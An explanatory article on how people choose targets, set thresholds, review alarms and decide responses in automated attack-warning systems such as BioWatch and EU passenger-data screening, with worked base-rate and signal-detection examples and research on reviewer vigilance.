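# Human operators and decision makers in automated monitoring systems for preventing mass-casualty attacks

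## What are these systems, and where do people sit in them?

A mass-casualty attack is a deliberate act meant to kill many people, such as a school shooting, the release of a pathogen or the launch of a nuclear missile. Governments, companies and schools run automated monitoring systems to detect signs of such attacks early. Sensors or software examine people, messages, goods or places and raise an alarm without a person having to start each check. An alarm means only that something may be part of an attack. A person still has to find out whether it is, and someone with authority has to decide what to do.

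No agreed number of deaths separates a mass-casualty attack from a smaller one. After the 2012 school shooting in Newtown, Connecticut, the U.S. Congress defined "mass killings" in law as three or more killings in a single incident; the FBI had earlier used four. Counts depend heavily on the definition, as the Congressional Research Service's *How to Define Mass Shootings* (2024) shows. For 2021 to 2023, the FBI listed 40 active-shooter incidents with at least three dead, leaving out gang violence and domestic disputes. The Gun Violence Archive, a non-profit that includes any incident with four people shot, dead or not, listed 1,965. Only a small fraction of the thousands of terrorist attacks each year cause mass casualties, and *A Preliminary Examination of the Prevalence and Correlates*, an article in the journal *Perspectives on Terrorism*, shows that the apparent size of that fraction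 also depends on the cut-off.

For monitoring, it is better to define a mass-casualty attack by intent than by death toll, because an attack stopped in time kills no one. Some researchers who study foiled shootings do this by looking for behaviour suggesting that the person meant to kill many people. But intent is harder to establish than a death toll.

The main kinds of system differ a good deal in what they watch and in who stands behind them.

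| System | What it watches | Who reviews an alarm | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen sensors | Air in cities and at large events | Laboratory staff and health officials | Local health authorities, with federal agencies |
| Passenger-data checks | Airline booking records | Staff of a government data unit | Police and border authorities |
| Gun-detecting cameras | Video of entrances, corridors and grounds | The vendor's monitoring staff or the site's own guards | Site managers, police |
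| Missile-warning networks | Infrared satellite and radar signals | Military watch officers | Political leaders and military commanders |
| Misuse monitors at AI companies | Users' exchanges with an AI model | The company's safety staff | The company, and the police after a referral (a report to them about a person) |

### The chain of stages

People choose what to look for and collect data before an alarm, and afterwards they review the case, decide what to do, act and learn from the result. Two systems with good public documentation show who does each of these tasks.

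BioWatch, which the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has run since 2003, samples the air of American cities for dangerous microbes. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/681 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), airlines send passengers' booking records to a national Passenger Information Unit, which looks for travellers who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime.

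In both systems, people choose what to look for. Federal agencies pick BioWatch's targets through a joint threat assessment, according to the Department of Homeland Security's fact sheet *BioWatch* (2026). The targets are six biological agents, according to *DHS Exploring New Methods to Replace BioWatch* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Under the directive, the unit's staff set the criteria for a suspicious booking together with the police and other authorities, and must review them regularly. They may not base the criteria on race, religion, political opinion or health, among other things.

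Collecting booking records takes little labour, but BioWatch needs a lot. Every day, local crews visit some 600 air collectors, remove the filters and carry them to a laboratory, producing 235,000 filter samples a year. The alarm is a laboratory result in BioWatch and, in the system that uses booking records, a software match with either a database of wanted people or the criteria. Much of the human contribution to a software match comes earlier, when somebody sets the threshold, the level of suspicion at which the system passes a case on.

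Then comes review. The directive requires the unit to examine every match individually "by non-automated means" before anything goes to the police. If the reviewer finds nothing that could support a reasonable suspicion, the unit must keep the match to itself, as the European Data Protection Board's *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025) makes explicit. (PNR stands for passenger name record, the booking data in question.)

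The decision makers usually work for a different organisation from the reviewers. A police or border authority that receives a match decides whether to examine the traveller. A BioWatch laboratory reports to the DHS National Operations Center, and federal and local officials then confer in pre-planned calls. The National Academies' *Strategies for Effective Improvements to the BioWatch System* (2018) notes that local health departments have typically had to manage the consequences. Decision makers can also choose not to act on an alarm, which is often the right choice at this stage.

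The last step, learning, leads back to the first. Passenger units may analyse old records to update their criteria or write new ones. BioWatch staff hold more than 100 exercises and drills a year, and the programme is now re-evaluating its list of biological agents.

### One alarm from start to finish

This example is invented, but it uses BioWatch's actual timings. At seven on a Monday morning, a worker puts a fresh filter into an air collector outside a railway station. The collector draws in air until seven on Tuesday morning, when the worker returns and drives the filter to the county laboratory. The filter is there by eleven. At seven that evening, the test is positive for the bacterium that causes tularaemia, an illness that people usually catch from ticks or rabbits but that an attacker could also spread through the air.

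By this point, 12 to 36 hours have passed since the microbe landed on the filter, according to GAO. The Department of Homeland Security gives 8 to 12 hours, but it counts only from when the worker picks up the filter.

The laboratory's director checks the run for contamination, finds none and reports the result. On the call that night, the city's health commissioner asks whether the neighbouring collectors were positive and learns that they were not. No hospital has seen unusual cases of pneumonia, and the FBI has no reports of a plot. The commissioner could close the station, hand out antibiotics to everyone who passed through it, or wait. She orders more samples, asks the hospitals to test for tularaemia and keeps the station open. Two days later the laboratory traces the signal to a harmless relative of the bacterium in soil from a nearby building site and adjusts the test. GAO describes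 real BioWatch false positives caused by natural "near-neighbours" of a threat agent.

Almost anyone involved could have changed the outcome. If the threat assessment had left tularaemia off the list, there would have been no alarm. If the worker had collected samples twice a day, the call could have come up to twelve hours sooner, and DHS names more frequent collection as the easiest way to cut the delay. If the release had been real, the people who breathed it in would have gone without treatment for the two days the commissioner waited.

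### What a machine can take over

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out the usual way to divide this work between people and machines. The model was meant to give an objective basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. It has four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A designer can automate each to a different degree.

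The degrees of automation are adapted from an older ten-step scale. At the bottom, the person does everything. A little higher, the computer offers a full set of options or narrows them to a few. Around the middle, it carries out its own suggestion if the person approves, and one step higher, it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it in time. At the top, it acts without involving the person.

The attempts to replace BioWatch show why it helps to distinguish the functions. From 2003 DHS worked on a "laboratory-in-a-box", known as Gen-3, that would collect air, test it every four to six hours and send the results to health officials over a network. Gen-3 would have automated acquisition and analysis and left the other two functions to people. DHS cancelled the purchase in April 2014 because a study had not confirmed a benefit large enough to justify the cost. Its current effort is aimed at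 analysis. It is holding a prize competition for algorithms that can find known, novel and unknown threats in the mixed genetic material of an environmental sample, and has named eight finalists (Newsroom America, *DHS S&T Names Eight Finalists*, 2026).

An algorithm of that kind would also automate part of the choosing stage, since it would no longer depend on a fixed list of microbes. Somebody would still have to decide how unusual a sample must look before the system alerts anyone. The model's four functions do not include choosing what to look for or learning afterwards, so a system could be fully automatic by the model's standard and still have people doing both.

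*Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) reports that evidence from many fields favours automating the collection and analysis of information and the carrying out of actions over automating decisions. It also reports that complex tasks are less suited to full automation. None of this evidence is specific to attack warning, but most of the systems in the table above follow the same pattern.

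*Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) recounts an objection by the human-factors researchers Dekker and Woods, who argue that lists of automation levels assume technology can simply replace people. Parasuraman and colleagues partly agree, since they hold that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it. If Gen-3 had gone ahead, the crews and technicians would have had a different job, perhaps looking after hundreds of unattended boxes and working out which positive results were faults.

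The model also clarifies three phrases common in debates about automation. A person is "in the loop" if the machine may gather, analyse and recommend, but nothing happens until the person selects the decision. A person is "on the loop" if the machine selects and carries out the decision while the person watches and can stop it. People are "out of the loop" if the machine does both and nobody can intervene in time. All three phrases concern the last two functions, selecting a decision and carrying it out. They do not specify how much the person knows, and a commissioner who is in the loop may depend entirely on a machine for what she knows about the air outside the station.

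### How to score the alarms

Five terms describe how well a system sorts threats from harmless cases. Suppose that it examines 1,000 cases, of which 10 are real threats.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threat | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are real threats, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Sensitivity is the share of real threats that set off an alarm, here 9 out of 10, or 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm, here 99 out of 990, or 10%. Precision is the share of alarms that are real threats, here 9 out of 108, or about 8%.

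People easily confuse the false-alarm rate with the proportion of alarms that are false. In this example the false-alarm rate is 10%, but 92% of the alarms are false. The proportion is usually even higher in practice, because real attacks are much rarer than one case in a hundred.

The fifth term is the threshold, and changing it changes most of the others. Suppose the operators, the people who run the system day to day, make it stricter, so that only 6 of the real threats and 20 of the harmless cases set off an alarm. Precision rises to 23%, and the reviewers have 26 cases to read instead of 108, but the system misses four threats instead of one. Deciding which setting is better requires a judgment about how bad a missed attack is compared with a false alarm, and a person has to make that judgment.

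Reviewers see only the 108 alarms in the table, so they never see the missed threat, which is among the other 892 cases. The European directive similarly requires a human check of every positive match, but not of the travellers whom the software does not flag.

The Department of Homeland Security calls BioWatch highly sensitive, meaning that it detects very small amounts of an agent. GAO uses "sensitivity" to mean the probability of detecting a targeted agent that is present. Neither is the probability of detecting an attack, which also depends on where the attacker releases the agent, how much of it there is, and whether it is wet or dry. A correct test result can also cause a false alarm, because a microbe's genetic material can be on the filter when nobody has attacked anyone. The department warns that a detection does not mean an attack has occurred.

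### What "separate" could mean

Whether such a system can run without people depends on the stage. Machines might replace the crews who fetch the filters, and perhaps the technicians, but it is much harder to see what would replace the officials who decide which microbes to treat as threats. Even in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment of near-total surveillance, where software sifts video and sound from everyone, human officers review what the software flags.

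A system can be judged only partly without judging its people. A laboratory can feed known samples into a detector and count how many it finds, but the system's benefits also depend on how people respond. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) cites estimates that BioWatch's early warning could cut casualties by a third and might halve deaths, and those estimates depend on people as much as on filters. When GAO examined the case for faster, autonomous detection in 2015, it found the benefits uncertain because they rested on assumptions about factors largely outside DHS's control, such as the speed of the response after a detection. Even a perfect sensor saves nobody if the commissioner who receives its alarms has learned to ignore them. Judging the people also requires judging the system, since a reviewer's record looks poor if the threshold upstream sends her 99 harmless cases for every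 nine real ones.

The remaining question is whether responsibility can pass from the people to the system. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) uses the same four functions to quantify the human share, assuming that the final action may come entirely from the person's choice, entirely from the machine's, or from a mixture. This measures the person's contribution, not their accountability for the result. An official who approves every recommendation after a glance contributes almost nothing, and might deserve more of the blame for that reason. Whether a system can run unattended does not settle the question either, because an agency that left one unattended for a year would still have chosen to do so.

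## Why are nearly all alarms false, and who decides how many there will be?

In the example of 1,000 cases above, one case in a hundred was a real threat, and 92% of the alarms were false. People planning a mass-casualty attack are far rarer than that, and their rarity alone can make nearly every alarm false, even when the software is very good.

Suppose a country screens 50 million people, of whom 50 are planning an attack. The software has a sensitivity of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which is probably better than any real system could manage. It flags 49 or 50 of the attackers and about 50,000 other people, so about one alarm in a thousand is real, a precision of 0.1%.

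Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer and shows where it comes from. The rule is simplest with odds:

odds after an alarm = odds before × (sensitivity ÷ false-alarm rate)

Before the alarm, the odds that a given person is an attacker are 1 to 1,000,000. The alarm multiplies those odds by 0.99 ÷ 0.001, or 990, to about 1 to 1,010. The person is still almost certainly harmless, even though they are almost a thousand times more likely to be an attacker than before. Perfect sensitivity would hardly help, since there is at most one more attacker to find. For half of the alarms to be real, the software could flag only one harmless person in a million.

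If reviewers spend half an hour on each of the 50,000 alarms, they will need about 25,000 hours, or 14 person-years at 1,800 hours a year. A national police force could afford this. The reviewers would spend about 500 hours for each attacker they find, assuming they recognise every attacker on the list. The workload depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate. At a rate of 1%, the country would need about 140 reviewers, even in a year when nobody was planning an attack.

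### Adding a second check

A second check, with a sensitivity of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, would clear all but 1,000 of the harmless people and still flag about 47 of the attackers. Precision would rise to about 4.5%, but the system would miss two or three more attackers. A third check as good as the second would leave 20 harmless people and about 45 attackers flagged.

These figures assume that each check makes its mistakes independently of the one before. That is often untrue, because the 50,000 people on the first list are the harmless people who look most like attackers on the evidence that the first check used. If one program flags a farmer because he buys a lot of fertiliser and watches videos of demolitions, a second program that reads the same records will probably flag him too, whereas a visit to the farm would clear him.

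The table shows what happens to the second check as the overlap grows. It keeps the sensitivity at 95% throughout.

| Share of the 50,000 harmless people flagged again | Harmless people left | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent checks) | 1,000 | 4.5% |
| 20% | 10,000 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 25,000 | 0.2% |
| 100% (the second check repeats the first) | 50,000 | 0.1% |

An agency may therefore gain more from a mediocre check on new evidence than from a very careful second reading of the old evidence.

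### Where to set the threshold

An alarm can be worth checking even if it is almost certainly false. It depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Let p be the probability that a case is a real threat, F the cost of passing on a harmless case and M the cost of leaving a real one. Passing the case on has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and leaving it has an expected cost of p × M. Passing it on is better when

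p ÷ (1 − p) > F ÷ M

A reviewer should pass a case on when the odds of a threat exceed the harm from a false alarm divided by the harm from a missed threat.

Suppose that missing an attacker is 10,000 times as bad as making a needless half-hour check. A check is then justified if the odds that the person is an attacker are better than 1 to 10,000, so an alarm with odds of about 1 to 1,000 is well worth the half hour. Since the odds were 1 to 1,000,000 before any evidence, the evidence must be more than 100 times as likely to come from an attacker as from a harmless person.

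This does not mean that the police should arrest everyone on the list. A wrongful arrest harms an innocent person far more than a check they may never hear about, so F is much larger. The police can also check people first and arrest later. Compared with that, arresting all 50,000 people at once would catch two or three more attackers and lead to the arrest of 49,000 more innocent people, about 20,000 for every extra attacker. On these grounds, it would be the better choice only if a miss were more than 20,000 times as bad as a wrongful arrest, and the law would normally forbid it anyway.

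The same reasoning applies to choosing the software's setting. Suppose a stricter setting would flag only 40 of the attackers and 5,000 harmless people. The looser setting finds nine or ten more attackers but raises 45,000 more false alarms, or about 4,700 for each additional attacker. Two officials could agree on all these facts and still choose differently, because one who considers a missed attacker as bad as 10,000 false alarms should choose the looser setting, while one who considers it as bad as 1,000 should choose the stricter one.

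No test of the software can settle which of them is right. To put a number on a miss, somebody has to judge how bad the deaths would be, and how likely it is that the attack would have failed anyway or that a warning would have stopped it. For a false alarm, they have to weigh an officer's time against a traveller's missed flight or the humiliation of being questioned as a suspected terrorist. Some of this is estimation, but much of it is value judgement, and the people who make those judgements are rarely those the police stop at the airport.

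Often nobody states a ratio, and the budget determines it. An agency with five reviewers can read 18,000 alarms a year at half an hour each. If the software produces 50,000, the manager has to tighten the threshold, hurry the reviewers or let alarms pile up. Any of these will change how many attackers the agency misses, even if the manager doesn't think of it that way.

### Choosing what counts as suspicious

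Before anyone can set a threshold, people have to decide what the software should look for. A European Commission staff paper (2020) gives examples of criteria for a suspicious airline booking: a last-minute ticket, paid for in cash, on a route drug traffickers favour; a journey longer and more expensive than a tourist or business traveller would choose; and luggage that does not fit the length of the stay.

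In Germany, the agencies that want a search propose the criteria. According to *Umsetzung des Urteils des Europäischen Gerichtshofs zur Anwendung der Flugpassagierdaten-Richtlinie in Deutschland*, a federal government answer to questions from members of parliament, the police or customs send the passenger unit a written request that lists features that raise suspicion and features that lower it. The unit turns the request into a search pattern, sometimes using stored passenger data to refine it so that as few people as possible fit. Every active pattern is based on what the police or customs already know about how particular offenders work.

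The Bundesregierung's *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025) reports that the unit was running 83 patterns in October 2025. The Federal Police had asked for 53 of them, customs for 27 and the Federal Criminal Police Office for three. The oldest had been running since December 2021.

These choices affect the number of false alarms as much as the threshold does. A pattern limited to a few smuggling routes has a higher base rate, because smugglers make up a larger share of the people on those routes, but it misses every smuggler who flies another route.

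### The dispute over data mining

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials became interested in data mining, which means searching large collections of records for patterns that might predict who is planning an attack. Congress stopped funding the best-known programme, Total Information Awareness, in 2003, but similar work continued elsewhere in government.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2006) argued in *Data Mining for Terrorists* that low base rates made it hopeless to search everyday data for terrorist plots. He assumed that Americans generate a trillion events a year, such as emails, phone calls and purchases, and that ten of them are part of real plots. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a system would raise a billion false alarms for every plot it found, and the police would have 27 million leads to investigate each day. Even if only one harmless event in a million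 set off an alarm, there would be 2,750 false alarms a day.

Schneier's numbers depend heavily on what he chose to count. One reader of the essay called the example "a bit rigged" because it compared the number of credit cards with the number of connections between people and events. If a system scored people instead of events, a false-alarm rate of 1% would flag about 3 million Americans. Reviewing them at half an hour each would still take more than 800 person-years, but that is a far smaller workload than 27 million leads a day.

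Schneier argues that credit-card companies mine data successfully because they have a well-defined profile to search for, fraud is common, and false alarms do little harm. Thieves use about 1% of American cards each year, and many of them buy the same sorts of goods. If an alarm is false, the company has only made an unnecessary phone call to the cardholder. Terrorist plots, by contrast, are rare, each is different, and a false alarm can bring FBI agents to an innocent person's door. Schneier would rather have people investigate possible plots and direct the computers than have computers decide whom to investigate.

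Jonas and Harper (2006), in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, added an argument that does not depend on base rates. Jonas was chief scientist of a data-analysis group at IBM, and Harper worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They pointed out that fraud models learn from thousands of known cases a year, but there were only one or two major terrorist incidents every few years, each planned differently. They argued that nobody could build a useful model from so few examples, and that searching for anything unusual would be no better, because everyone is unusual in some way and a terrorist can deliberately act normally.

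Jonas and Harper's main evidence is an experiment from the days after the 2001 attacks. Hank Asher, the owner of a data company called Seisint, searched American records for people with characteristics that he thought might suggest ties to terrorism. The main ones included ethnicity and religion, which the European directive would not allow. He eventually listed the 1,200 people he considered the biggest threats, five of whom were hijackers. Jonas and Harper stress that more than 99% of the list was wrong, even though Asher already knew who had carried out the attacks and how.

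They also objected that American law requires police to have specific facts about a person even for a brief stop, so a pattern would have to fit the planning of an attack without fitting any common lawful behaviour. And they doubted that the public would accept the investigation of so many people. They thought that some people, with the 2001 attacks in mind, might agree to investigating 1% of the population, but that fewer would accept 5%, and fewer still 10%, or 30 million people.

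In *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), the National Research Council also judged data mining less useful against terrorism than for helping companies spot consumer fraud, because so little is known about which patterns point to an attack. It warned that even well-managed programmes were likely to produce many false positives, especially if they were highly automated. According to a press account repeated on the blog The Noisy Channel (2008), the report describes the automated identification of terrorists as "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal" of technology development.

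People who worked with such tools disagreed. In testimony to the US Senate, Taipale (2007) answered Jonas and Harper by defending the need for predictive tools in counterterrorism and arguing that technical safeguards, such as tamper-proof audit records, could support existing oversight. Abbott Analytics' *Data Mining and Terrorism... Counterpoint* (2010) responded to Schneier's claim that the false-positive rate could never be made low enough. The Noisy Channel argued that every data-mining technique yields false positives, so it matters more whether a technique works better than the alternatives.

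The most useful reply, from an anonymous reader commenting under Schneier's essay, draws on public health. Doctors diagnose a rare disease in stages. They screen many people with a test that misses few cases, then use a more complex and more specific test on the small group that remains. If the first test produces too many false positives, they change it. Low precision after the first stage is therefore normal, and it is tolerable as long as the second stage is cheap and does little harm. The commenter still agreed with Schneier about terrorism, arguing that no screening test for plots worked well enough to be useful.

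That seems to be the real point of disagreement. Under the cost rule, low base rates alone do not make data mining useless. Asher's list had a precision of about 0.4%, four times that of the software in the worked example, and a team could have read all 1,200 names in 600 hours. Had he produced it on 10 September, reading it would have been well worth the time. But he produced it after the attacks, using knowledge of the hijackers' methods, so it is no evidence that anyone could have produced it in advance.

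The argument about missing patterns is therefore stronger than the argument about false alarms. The worked example assumed software 990 times more likely to flag an attacker than a harmless person. By 2006, nobody had shown that such software was possible for terrorist plots. Programs have since become much better at reading text, but their developers still have few real plots to test them on.

Jonas and Harper accepted the use of computers and recommended what they called subject-based analysis, which starts from a known suspect and follows the links to other people. Two of the 2001 hijackers were already suspects, living in the United States under their own names. The distinction between this method and the one they opposed is important for the European system, which uses both.

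### European passenger data as a test

In 2019, according to the European Commission's staff paper, software flagged 0.59% of the passengers whose data the national units had collected, and reviewers passed on 0.11% of all those passengers to the police or other authorities. The figures for 2018 were 0.25% and 0.04%. Reviewers discarded about four out of five alarms in both years.

The European Commission's *On the review of Directive 2016/681* (2020) judged the system positively overall. It took the small share of passengers passed on as a sign that the system was picking out high-risk travellers without disturbing the rest. The small share does support the claim about disturbance, but it doesn't show that the selected passengers were high-risk, because randomly selecting 0.11% of passengers would disturb just as few people and find almost no criminals. The Commission also acknowledged that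 the national statistics were not standardised enough for hard quantitative analysis, and it relied partly on individual success stories.

By the spring of 2019, Germany's software had found 94,098 matches between airline booking records and police databases. Officers checked them by hand and confirmed 277, or 0.3%. The German government denied that the software was at fault and blamed the booking records, because most airlines did not collect or send dates of birth or other details that would identify a traveller reliably (Bundesregierung, *Nutzung von Fluggastdaten beim Zoll*, 2019).

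If the government was right, the number of false alarms depended heavily on the content of airlines' booking forms, which legislators can change. The Commission's 2020 review suggested that the EU might need to make airlines collect dates of birth. Two EU regulations adopted since then will make airlines send data from the boarding process as well, partly to check the booking records, but the central router for those data was not yet working in June 2026.

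The proportion of alarms that survive review has risen a great deal since 2019. The table uses the answers already mentioned, the Bundesregierung's *Aktueller Stand der Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland und in der Europäischen Union* for 2022 and 2023, and its newest answer, *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026).

| Period | Alarms | Passed on after review | Share |
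|---|---|---|---|
| Up to spring 2019 | 94,098 matches | 277 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 237,700 matches | 24,561 | 10% |
| 2021 | 309,696 matches | 46,958 | 15% |
| 2022 | 441,608 matches | 87,845 | 20% |
| 2023 | 383,778 matches | 68,856 | 18% |
| 2024 | 214,240 cases | 89,982 | 42% |
| 2025 | 247,042 cases | 100,406 | 41% |

The jump in 2024 is at least partly due to a change in what was counted. Before 2024 the government counted single matches, and one traveller on one flight can set off several. Since 2024 it has counted cases, each of which may contain several matches. The rise from 0.3% to 20% came before that change, so either the data or the matching probably improved. Reviewers also had new instructions from 2023, after a ruling by the EU's highest court.

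When a German reviewer confirms a match, this usually means only that the traveller, or the traveller's document, appears to be the one in the police database. A precision of 41% is therefore consistent with the claim that nearly all alarms are false. Of the 100,406 cases passed on in 2025, 76,204 came from alerts for objects, not people. The government has no evaluation of what happened in those cases.

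The alerts for people led the police to the right person 12,819 times in 2025. Of these cases, 5,408 were for an open check, 2,848 for finding out the person's whereabouts, 2,549 for discreet observation and 458 for refusal of entry. The other 1,556 were for arrest, about one for every 114,000 passengers. Most of the alerts probably had nothing to do with terrorism, since in 2021 88% of those for people whom the police met were classed as general serious crime.

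The government does not report how many of these travellers were planning an attack. If ten of them were in 2025, which is a generous assumption, the software's precision at finding attackers would have been 0.004%. Its precision at finding people and objects on police lists is about 41%, because there are far more of those than there are attackers. The base rate depends on what the operators say they are looking for, so the same alarm can be a success by one standard and false by the other.

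This evidence supports the argument for low-effort, staged checks fairly well. The German unit has 100 posts. If its staff each spent 1,800 hours a year only reviewing alarms, they could spend about 44 minutes on each case. They also have other work, including more than 7,000 search requests in 2025, so the real figure must be lower, but the half hour in the worked example is not far off. For travellers who have to show a passport on arrival anyway, the next check adds little burden.

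That next check also brings in new evidence. The reviewer in the passenger unit compares the booking details with the police alert, and can't recover a date of birth that the airline never sent. The border officer has the passenger's passport and can see the passenger in person. If the police don't find the wanted person, the alarm was not necessarily false, because some people book a flight and never board it.

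The German figures are much less informative about Jonas and Harper's main argument. Matching names against police lists is close to the subject-based analysis that they favoured. In 2019 the software could not yet search for patterns, so the 94,098 matches don't show whether patterns can reveal unknown terrorists. Pattern searches produced only 4,615 of the 247,042 cases in 2025, and the government does not say how many of those were confirmed on review. Nearly all the patterns active in October 2025 came from the Federal Police and customs, which probably have many more past smugglers than past attackers to learn from.

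The Commission describes one success of the kind that Jonas and Harper thought so unlikely. One country's criteria flagged a traveller who might have been heading to a terrorist training camp. The person's travel history showed earlier trips to the same place and attempts to hide the destination, and investigators later confirmed that the person was involved in a violent extremist organisation. This is a good example of a pattern search followed by a check on further evidence. But the Commission does not say how many harmless travellers fitted the same criteria, so nobody can work out the precision.

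In several countries, staff of the passenger units told the Commission that the police and other authorities gave them little feedback on the cases they had passed on. The authorities cited confidentiality, data protection and the length of investigations. One country reported that its authorities saw no legal basis for telling the unit what had become of individual travellers. The staff who maintain the criteria there have to judge whether a pattern is too broad without knowing what happened to the people it flagged.

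## How reliable are people at judging alarms?

The calculations so far assumed that reviewers recognise every attacker among the alarms they read. Real reviewers miss some, and since the 1940s psychologists have studied when and why. Most of their evidence comes from laboratories, where students look for a letter, a gauge reading or an aircraft on a screen. Few experimenters have tested people who judge alarms about attacks, so the case for applying the laboratory findings to them depends largely on whether professionals in similar jobs, such as airport screeners and radiologists, make the same mistakes as the students.

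### Attention over a long watch

During the Second World War, the British air force wanted to know why its radar operators missed signals late in a patrol. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test to study this and published the results in 1948. Volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank clock face in equal steps. The pointer occasionally made a double jump, and they pressed a key whenever they saw one. They missed more of the double jumps after the first half hour than during it.

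A guard who watches live video has a similar job. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Study Suggests Repetition of Rare Events Could Reduce Screening Mistakes* (2013) describes experiments that simulated surveillance with several cameras. Participants who were shown only two threats in two hours missed them about 45% of the time, according to FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013). Their error rate fell when threats came more often, so the length of the watch can't fully explain the misses.

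These results apply much more to systems in which people must catch a brief signal than to those in which they can look again. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the older experiments used signals that quickly disappeared, whereas a radiologist's image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. A guard who looks away for five seconds may miss a man carrying a rifle across a car park, but a reviewer in a passenger-data unit can reread a booking.

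*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier studies, reports that people monitor an automated system less carefully when other tasks compete for their attention. The review found this in both experts and beginners, and simple practice did not eliminate it.

### When threats are rare

People are more likely to miss a target if they rarely see one, even when they have plenty of time. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to search simulated images of baggage. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the share of targets they missed rose fourfold when one image in a hundred contained a target, instead of one in two.

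There are two quite different ways in which a person could come to miss more targets. They could get worse at telling targets from harmless objects, or they could demand more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates these with two formulas:

ability: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

strictness: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of real targets that the person reports. The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The table shows how the results change when a person with an ability of 2 becomes stricter.

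| Strictness (c) | Targets missed | Harmless images reported |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 7% |
| 1 | 50% | 2% |

The person in the bottom row is as good at the task as the person in the top row, but misses three times as many targets.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to see whether strictness or ability changes when targets are rarer. In each comparison, people did a search task with targets in about half of the images and again with targets in 30% or fewer. When targets were rarer, strictness rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, a very large effect, and ability showed no reliable change.

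The true effect is probably somewhat smaller. Larger experiments found smaller shifts, which can happen when small studies that find little or no effect go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons. Most experiments had targets in 2% to 5% of images, and very few had them in less than 1%. In the worked example above, one alarm in a thousand was real, so applying these results to attack monitoring means extrapolating a long way.

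Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of an urban hospital's breast-screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers, according to *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed fewer. This is unusually good evidence because the images were identical and only the setting changed.

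Wolfe's group also had newly trained airport screeners search several sets of images, as Hopkin describes in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. The first three sets contained few banned objects, the fourth contained many and the last contained few again. The screeners found a larger share of the objects in the fourth set, and some of the improvement carried over to the last. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and beginners across all their studies.

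People are partly right to require stronger evidence when targets are rarer. If targets fall from half of all cases to 1%, the odds that a case is a target before anyone examines it fall from 1:1 to 1:99. Under the cost rule in the previous section, the evidence has to be 99 times as strong to justify passing a case on. A higher threshold is a mistake only if it is higher than this rule justifies. It is probably too high for airport screeners, who can open a suspicious bag in a few minutes.

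People who rarely find anything may also stop searching sooner, so they report that an image is clear before they have looked at the part with the gun in it. Such misses don't depend on how people weigh evidence. Unless time is very short, stopping that early is a poor way to search, however someone ranks the harm of a miss against that of a false alarm.

#### The effect of feedback

Feedback makes the low-prevalence effect larger. In the experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined, telling people after each image whether they were right was associated with an extra shift of almost one standard deviation. This is probably because people learn to expect nothing when nearly all the feedback confirms that nothing was there.

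Staff of European passenger units hear little about what happened to the travellers they referred, so they may suffer less from the effect than laboratory volunteers do. But without that feedback, they also don't know whether their criteria work.

Without feedback, people can drift in the opposite direction. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which participants sorted items one at a time along a continuous scale. As one category became rare, participants widened it to include items they had previously left out. Reviewing messages for violent intent may be closer to this task than to searching a suitcase, because the difference between a dark joke and a threat is also a matter of degree. A reviewer who has seen no real threats for months might start to treat angry messages as threats. In searches of images, however, withholding feedback has generally weakened the shift towards strictness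 without reversing it.

#### What this does to the choice of threshold

Whoever sets a system's threshold also determines how rare real threats are among the alarms, and so what share of them reviewers are likely to miss. In the earlier example, a loose setting flagged 49 or 50 attackers, while a strict one flagged 40 but raised 45,000 fewer false alarms. If reviewers missed 20% of the attackers in the strict setting's shorter list and 30% in the longer one, they would find 32 attackers with the strict setting and about 35 with the loose one, so the loose setting's advantage would shrink from nine or ten attackers to about three. These rates are invented, but the difference between them is modest by laboratory standards. If reviewers missed 35% of those in the longer list, the advantage would almost disappear, and the agency would still have to read 45,000 extra files.

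### Following the machine, and trusting its silence

Reviewers usually see the machine's assessment before they make their own, and it can mislead them in either direction, a problem psychologists call automation bias. Reviewers can follow a false alarm despite contrary evidence (an error of commission) or overlook a real threat because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission).

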